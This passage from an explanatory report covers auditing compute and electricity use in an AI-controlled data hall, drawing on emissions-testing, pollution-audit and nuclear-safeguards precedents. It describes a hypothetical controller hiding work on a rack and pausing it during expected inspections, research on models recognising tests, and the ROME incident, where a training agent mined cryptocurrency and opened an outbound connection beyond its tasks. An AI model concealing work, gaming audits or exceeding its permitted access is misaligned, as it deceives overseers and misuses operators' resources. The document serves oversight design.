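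Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable emissions instruments to three diesel cars and driving them over five routes in California, including motorways, city streets and a mountain road (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). California's regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

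| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the standard | About half the standard |
| B | 5 to 20 times the standard | Just over a third of the standard |
| C | At or below the standard, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

The team had checked the cars beforehand and found no faults. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars and could not explain the gap from road measurements alone. But DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the study with raising the questions that led regulators to the software. EPA issued its first notice in September 2015 and announced a week later that it would add screening for such software to its checks.

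The laboratory instruments had correctly measured what the cars emitted during a laboratory test, but regulators had assumed that the cars emitted the same amount on the road. The award for the road study that found the error was about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), far less than the $2.8 billion criminal penalty Volkswagen later agreed to pay.

### Inspections that a facility can predict

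A predictable schedule can cause the same problem without any special software. Some US air monitors run only one day in six, on dates that EPA publishes. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, because polluters held emissions down while the monitors were on. The effect was strongest when a city was at high risk of breaking the limits.

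The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found a similar pattern. At sites that monitored one day in three, fine-particle pollution averaged about 9% higher when the monitor was off, and even at sites meant to run daily it averaged about 4% higher. The evaluation found no proof of malicious behaviour at any particular site. It recommended that EPA restrict access to the monitoring schedule and regularly compare the monitors' readings with other measurements, and EPA agreed.

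For the data hall, the simplest remedy is to visit without notice. Suppose the controller runs hidden work on rack 41 for 42 of the week's 168 hours, and stops whenever it expects a visitor. An auditor would never find the work on an announced visit, but would have a 25% chance on an unannounced visit at a random hour. Ten such visits would give the auditor a 94% chance of finding it at least once, provided some took place at night. Unannounced visits burden the site, which has to provide an escort at short notice, and the auditor, who has to travel at odd hours.

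It may also be hard to surprise a controller that manages the gates and door locks. It could shut down the hidden work while the auditor walks from the car park to the hall. The auditor should check whether the rack meter's readings fell around the time they arrived, and also compare inspected hours with uninspected ones.

Continuous measurement avoids the problem because it leaves no hours uninspected. Most of its cost and disruption comes at installation, when electricians may have to switch off one rack at a time. It also creates a temptation to let the meter fail at convenient times. The US Acid Rain Program, which limits pollution from power plants, gives plants a strong reason to keep their monitors working. When too much data is missing, EPA fills the gap with the highest value from the recent past, as a guest explained in a podcast from Resources. An auditor could similarly treat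 every missing hour from a rack meter as an hour in which all 25 accelerators ran at full power, unless other evidence shows otherwise.

Some checks can't run all the time, such as sending test requests to a model to see whether it is the one the operator declared. These checks should resemble normal work as closely as possible. The auditor could send the test requests through an ordinary customer account, at ordinary times and in ordinary amounts. This uses some machine time and requires someone to maintain a convincing account, but it avoids interrupting the hall for a special inspection.

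### Controllers that may recognise a test

A language-model controller might detect subtler cues than the angle of a steering wheel. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. It could for all six models. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier at the best layer would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

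The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing a model's written reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. Even so, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

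None of this research involved a controller running a facility, so nobody knows how often one would change its behaviour during an audit. Until there is better evidence, the auditor should give little weight to good behaviour during an inspection the controller can recognise, and more to readings from meters that run continuously.

### The Gujarat experiment on auditors

The auditor may also have reasons to report falsely. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose their auditors and often paid them less than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements.

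Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with the state's regulator. It covered 473 plants. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a package of changes, and the other 240 kept the old system. For the chosen plants:

- The researchers assigned an auditor at random, so the plant could not choose a lenient one.
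- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund. At 45,000 rupees, it was nearly double the average fee that plants in the other group reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of plants as above the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while repeat checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system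 can't explain the whole improvement.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their water pollution. This estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group, and the fall was 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above that limit.

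The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the engineers doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

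An operator of a data hall has the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Its customers could instead pay into a common fund that assigns auditors, and a second auditor could repeat about ten of the 52 weekly audits each year. Any bonus for the original auditor should depend on how well its results agree with those repeats and with the test diversions, because paying for each alarm would encourage false alarms.

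The Department of Justice used a partial version of this with Volkswagen. Under the plea agreement, the company proposed three candidates for an independent compliance monitor, and prosecutors chose one, with the option to ask for more names. But Volkswagen still had to hire the monitor, so this arrangement is less independent than the one in Gujarat.

### When an AI system does the auditing

AI systems can read far more records than people can, but this is useful only if their mistakes differ from the controller's and from each other's.

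*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the errors rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

As a rough example, if two AI auditors each missed 10% of false records and their misses were independent, both would miss a given false record 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.77, both would miss it about 7.9% of the time, so the second auditor would add very little. With a correlation of 0.2, both would miss it 2.8% of the time. Forecasting is a different task and GPT-4o is an old model, so the correlation for audit work could be higher or lower.

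Buying the auditor from another company probably helps, but only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also among more accurate models, including ones from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. An operator who picks the two best models on the market as controller and auditor may therefore end up with two systems that accept the same false record.

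An AI auditor should receive the meter readings and customers' job lists directly from their sources, because even a very different model will repeat the controller's errors if it reads only the controller's data.

An AI auditor can partly make up for lower reliability by reading more records. In case 2, a person checking 56 random job records would expect to find about three of the 84 false ones. If an AI auditor read all 1,600, caught 60% of the false records and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct ones, it would flag about 95 records, about 50 of them false. A person could then check all 95 and get a much better idea of how much machine time was misused.

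The calculation fails if the AI auditor's misses follow a pattern. If all 84 false records have descriptions that look plausible to it, it will miss them even if it reads every record. It would still flag about 45 correct records, so it would seem to be working. A person should therefore also check a random sample of the records it did not flag. If it had missed all 84, a sample of 56 would again have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

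People should also decide which records the AI auditor has to cover, because Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts by relying on an AI agent's search. Someone has to be on site anyway to count the accelerators and inspect the seals. A person should approve any decision to dismiss an alarm, at least until test diversions have shown how often the AI auditor dismisses real alarms. The AI auditor should get no more warning of those tests than human staff do, which means keeping the test plans out of its files and off any system it shares with the controller.

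## Following up a discrepancy and stating the result

An alarm means only that a figure looks wrong. In case 1, the weekly balance shows 4.2 MWh more electricity entering the hall than the report accounts for. The cause could be a faulty meter, a bookkeeping mistake, an unrecorded repair or an unauthorised job. Even in a good audit, most alarms may have innocent causes, so the auditor should rule those out before looking for diversion.

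### How likely an alarm is to mean diversion

Suppose that 1% of weeks contain a diversion like case 1. Nobody knows the true rate, so this figure is only an illustration. With the alarm set at 2.2 MWh, the balance catches 93% of these diversions and raises a false alarm in 5% of honest weeks. Out of 10,000 weeks:

- 100 contain a diversion, and 93 of those raise an alarm.
- 9,900 are honest, and 495 of those raise an alarm.

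Of the 588 alarms, 93 are real, so one alarm means about a 16% chance of diversion.

A second check can change the estimated chance of diversion a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it is equally accurate, it will raise an alarm in about 86 of the 93 weeks with a diversion and about 25 of the 495 false-alarm weeks. Two alarms therefore mean about a 78% chance of diversion. If the second check raises no alarm, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

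Suppose the auditor repeats the balance using the electricity supplier's meter but keeps the controller's figures for computing, cooling and losses. Those figures contribute most of the error in both calculations, so about 60% of the false alarms would happen again. A second alarm would raise the chance of diversion to only about 23%.

| Weeks with a diversion | After one alarm | After a second alarm that shares most of the first one's error | After an independent second alarm |
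|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 3% | 26% |
| 1% | 16% | 23% | 78% |
| 10% | 67% | 77% | 97% |

In the 1% example, if bookkeeping mistakes and forgotten equipment set off the alarm in another 5% of weeks without diversion, the chance of diversion after one alarm would be only about 9%.

### Preserving the evidence

Before looking for a cause, the auditor copies everything the investigation might need. This includes the report as the controller filed it, the job log, the readings stored inside the meters, the camera footage, and the controller's settings and recent commands. Some of this evidence could otherwise be lost, because cameras record over old footage and restarting a computer erases anything it held only in memory.

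The auditor then hashes the copies, sends the hashes to an outside party and notes who has handled the originals. Until this is finished, staff shouldn't update the inventory, restart the logger or recalibrate a meter, because that could remove the evidence of what went wrong.

The auditor also has to decide how far to restrict the controller's access. After every alarm, the operator should remove the controller's permission to change or delete stored records. The controller doesn't need that permission to run the hall. The auditor should also keep notes and messages about the investigation on systems that the controller can't search.

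Stronger restrictions have drawbacks. Taking over job scheduling would delay customers' work, and a badly managed handover of the cooling could overheat the room. Either step might also stop the suspicious activity before the auditor has recorded it. A reasonable rule is to confirm the meter reading first, and then stop the controller from starting or ending jobs on the affected racks. If a seal is broken, or the log no longer matches a hash the auditor holds, the operator should switch to manual control as soon as that is safe, because someone may be destroying evidence.

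US nuclear plants that hold large amounts of weapons-usable material face a similar choice under a federal rule, eCFR's *Alarm resolution*. If the estimated sudden loss of this material exceeds five "formula kilograms", a weighted measure of uranium and plutonium, the plant must suspend the processing related to the alarm unless stopping would make the alarm harder to resolve. Continuous processes may run for another 24 hours while staff check the records and calculations for mistakes.

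### Ruling out innocent explanations

The auditor checks the meter first, then the boundary and the calculation, then any legitimate use that the report left out. Each explanation would leave different signs in the data.

| Explanation | What the data would show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty meter | The discrepancy rises and falls with the hall's total load | Compare the supplier's meter, or fit a portable one to the same cable |
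| Wrong clock | Too much energy in some hours and too little in others | Compare the meter's clock with an outside time source |
| Unlisted equipment | The feed reads high, but the racks match the report | Follow the cables again |
| Wrong stock reading | A positive discrepancy one week and a negative one the next | Repeat the battery and fuel readings |
| Bookkeeping mistake | The gap matches a missing entry, or two copies of a figure differ | Recalculate from the original records |
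| Legitimate unreported use | A rack draws power, and documents older than the alarm explain why | Ask the technician and whoever received the work |
| Diversion | Power or machine time went to work that nobody can account for | Trace the jobs, their network traffic and their results |

A discrepancy of about 4.2 MWh could also arise if the auditor's feed meter read 1.9% high. That error would change with the hall's load, from about 21 kW at 1.1 MW to about 29 kW at 1.5 MW, while twenty-five accelerators running steadily would add about 25 kW at all times. Checking the supplier's meter should settle the question sooner, because it would read about 218.4 MWh if the auditor's meter were faulty and about 222.6 MWh if the hall had really used the electricity.

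In case 1, the rack meters show that rack 41 is drawing the extra power. If every rack's reading had matched the report, the auditor would instead look for another load on the feed, such as a new pump or a contractor's heater.

An explanation also has to be large enough to account for the discrepancy. A forgotten 2 kW pump uses 0.34 MWh in a week, which leaves almost 3.9 MWh unexplained. Similarly, the eCFR rule lets a plant attribute an alarm to a clerical or arithmetic error only if the error clearly caused it.

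The next possibility is legitimate use that nobody reported. Staff may have been testing repaired machines, or the discrepancy may be one of the audit's own test diversions, which the person who holds the sealed test plan can confirm. For any other explanation, the auditor should ask for documents that predate the alarm and that the controller couldn't have written. In case 1, a repair company's job sheet might show that a technician returned the 25 accelerators to service on Sunday evening, just before the week began. If so, rack 41's meter should show power use starting at about that time.

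Case 2 doesn't trigger an alarm in the weekly balance, so the sampled job records would have to reveal the discrepancy. The auditor first checks whether the owner's list of requested jobs is complete. If it is, somebody may have submitted project B's jobs under project A's account, in which case project B's owner should have the results. If no customer has the results, diversion becomes more likely.

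### Looking for diversion

Once the auditor has ruled out the innocent explanations, they try to find out what ran, who benefited, how long it lasted and whether it happened in other weeks. The controller's commands may show whether it had the correct information. If it sent jobs to rack 41 during the week and reported the rack as off, it did have that information, which fits the earlier definition of falsification. If a technician started the machines by hand and the controller received no data from them, an omission is more likely.

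Network records showing traffic between rack 41 and an unfamiliar address would give the auditor a lead on who was receiving the work. The auditor could also compare the times of that traffic with the times of the controller's commands.

### The ROME incident

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes an alarm of this kind that the developers of an AI agent called ROME had to investigate while training it. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. ROME could use software tools and run code, but it was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

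The team first learned of the problem from a firewall rather than from its training records. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to probe or reach the internal network and traffic patterns consistent with cryptocurrency mining.

The team treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected either misconfigured outgoing traffic settings or an outside intruder. But the violations kept recurring across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

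The developers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system data and the records of the agent's training. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs for those episodes showed that the agent itself had started the tool calls that led to the traffic.

The developers found that the agent had used GPU capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. In another instance, which they considered the most striking, it had opened a connection from a cloud machine to an outside address. Such a connection can allow remote access even when a firewall checks incoming traffic. None of this was in the agent's instructions or required by its tasks.

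The evidence that the agent was responsible is fairly strong, because the firewall alerts and the agent's logs were separate records that repeatedly matched. The evidence for why it acted this way is weaker. The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of using tools during reinforcement learning, but the logs they describe show only what the agent did.

Their account also leaves out most of what a resource auditor would want to know, including how much GPU capacity went to mining, how long the mining lasted, how many episodes involved it and when the incident took place. The team later analysed the logs from its whole dataset, but reported only the categories of unsafe behaviour, without counts. Readers therefore can't tell how much mining took place before the first alert, or whether the firewall missed some of it. Recording the accelerator-hours used in each episode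 and comparing them with what the training needed might have answered some of these questions.

### How nuclear inspectors treat anomalies

Nuclear inspectors investigate unusual findings without assuming that anyone has diverted material. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes, and inspectors follow them up to determine how significant they are.

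The IAEA's definition of "discrepancy" is broader than the one used for the data hall. It covers an inconsistency within a plant's records, or between those records and a country's reports or inspectors' observations. Inspectors consider a discrepancy resolved when they find an innocent cause or another satisfactory explanation. If they can't, they may conclude that declared material is missing.

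An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that limits the agency's ability to reach a conclusion. Anomalies can include a large gap in the material balance, refusing inspectors access, tampering with their equipment, or making a significant change to a plant without reporting it. A data hall auditor could adopt this definition, so that an operator couldn't prevent a finding by refusing to open rack 41.

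If a country's explanations are inadequate, the IAEA can consult it and carry out a special inspection, which may involve extra visits or access to more places and information. The agency usually tells the country the results of an inspection within 60 days, including any discrepancies and whether they have been resolved. It also considers unresolved findings when it draws wider conclusions about a country. *Unifying Questions, Inconsistencies, Discrepancies, and Anomalies* notes that the agency has assessed similar kinds of information through two different processes, and recommends combining them. An auditor of an AI-controlled facility can avoid this by keeping one list of open questions about meters, logs and job records.

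The US eCFR rule also sets deadlines. A plant must find the nature and cause of each alarm within a period the regulator has approved. If it fails, it must phone the regulator within 24 hours, or on the next working day after a weekend or holiday. If material really is missing, the plant must work out how much, return it if possible, correct the records and, where appropriate, change its controls to prevent a repeat.

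The rule for when to respond to a missing object is simpler than the rule for a gap in a balance. *Standard Format and Content Acceptance Criteria for the Material Control and Accounting*, guidance from the US nuclear regulator (NRC), recommends that a plant begin its response whenever an item is missing, unless the missing items contain less than 50 grams of the relevant material in total.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

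After the investigation, the auditor has to tell readers how much confidence to place in the result. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board recognises two levels of confidence. Its standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers audits of information other than past financial results, which could include a facility's use of resources.

For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states a positive opinion, such as that the report is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and states the conclusion in negative form. The sample wording in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) begins, "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe".

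Readers can easily confuse limited assurance with reasonable assurance, so a limited assurance report must state that its level of assurance is substantially lower. Neither level corresponds to a fixed probability. A 95% chance of detecting a misstatement doesn't automatically amount to reasonable assurance, because the auditor must also consider how reliable the evidence is and what the tests left out.

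The same report can give both reasonable and limited assurance, since the IAASB allows separate conclusions about separate subjects. For the data hall, independent meters might support reasonable assurance about total electricity use, while a small sample of job records supports only limited assurance about what the work was for.

An auditor who finds a material misstatement can no longer give a clean conclusion. A misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who use the report. In case 1, the missing 4.2 MWh is 1.9% of the hall's electricity. A customer checking an energy bill might not mind that gap, but a regulator looking for undisclosed computing would. So the auditor and the people relying on the audit should agree on a threshold before the week begins.

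The form of the conclusion then depends on how far the problem extends:

- A qualified conclusion accepts the report "except for" a stated problem.
- An adverse conclusion rejects the report because the misstatement affects it too widely.
- A disclaimer gives no conclusion, because the auditor couldn't get enough evidence and the possible effects are widespread.

ISSA 5000 is set to replace ISAE 3000 for sustainability reports, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. The 2025 model wording follows ISSA 5000 but keeps the two levels of assurance and the "except for" form.

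### Wording a finding for each case

A useful finding states the period and the boundary, the smallest misstatement that the audit would probably have caught, what the auditor didn't test, and which evidence came from the controller. It should also separate the misstatement from its cause. For case 1, if nobody has explained why rack 41 was running, the finding could read:

This audit covers electricity use in the data hall, including its cooling plant, for one full week, Monday through Sunday. The controller reported 218.4 MWh, but the auditor's meter on the grid feed recorded 222.6 MWh. The meter on rack 41, which the controller reported as switched off, recorded 4.2 MWh. The report therefore omits about 4,200 accelerator-hours. The auditor has not established what those accelerators were doing or why the report omits their use. The site-wide balance had about a 95% chance of detecting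 an omission of 4.4 MWh, and the rack meters would probably have revealed even one accelerator running in a rack reported as off. The balance used the controller's figures for computing, cooling and electrical losses. The auditor did not test what the other 168,000 accelerator-hours were for.

The 4.4 MWh is the alarm level of 2.2 MWh plus 1.645 standard errors of 1.34 MWh each.

For case 2, suppose the auditor's sample of 56 job records contained three that project A's owner had not requested:

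> This audit covers the same hall and 168 hours. The auditor's meters agree with the reported total of 218.4 MWh, within measurement error. The auditor also drew 56 of project A's 1,600 job records at random, and the project's owner had not requested three of those jobs. The auditor estimates that about 4,300 of the 80,000 accelerator-hours booked to project A went to something else, with a 95% range of about 900 to 12,000. The sample had about a 95% chance of including at least one false record if 4,200 of the hours were false, provided the owner could recognise every false record. The auditor did not test the records for project B, maintenance or idle time, and has not established who benefited from the three jobs. The job log came from the controller. The auditor's hashes show that nobody has changed the log since the controller committed to it, but not that its entries were true.

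Both findings give the probability of detecting a misstatement of a stated size, which may be too high if somebody is trying to defeat the audit. According to the IAASB's model reports, fraud is harder to detect than error because it can involve collusion, forgery, deliberate omissions or someone overriding the controls. If signs of any of these emerge during the investigation, the auditor should recalculate or withdraw the probabilities.

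If the auditor had used only meters in case 2, "The audit found no discrepancies" would be true, but a reader would probably take it to mean that project A had received all 80,000 hours. The auditor should instead write that the meters agree with the reported total and that nobody tested what the work was for.
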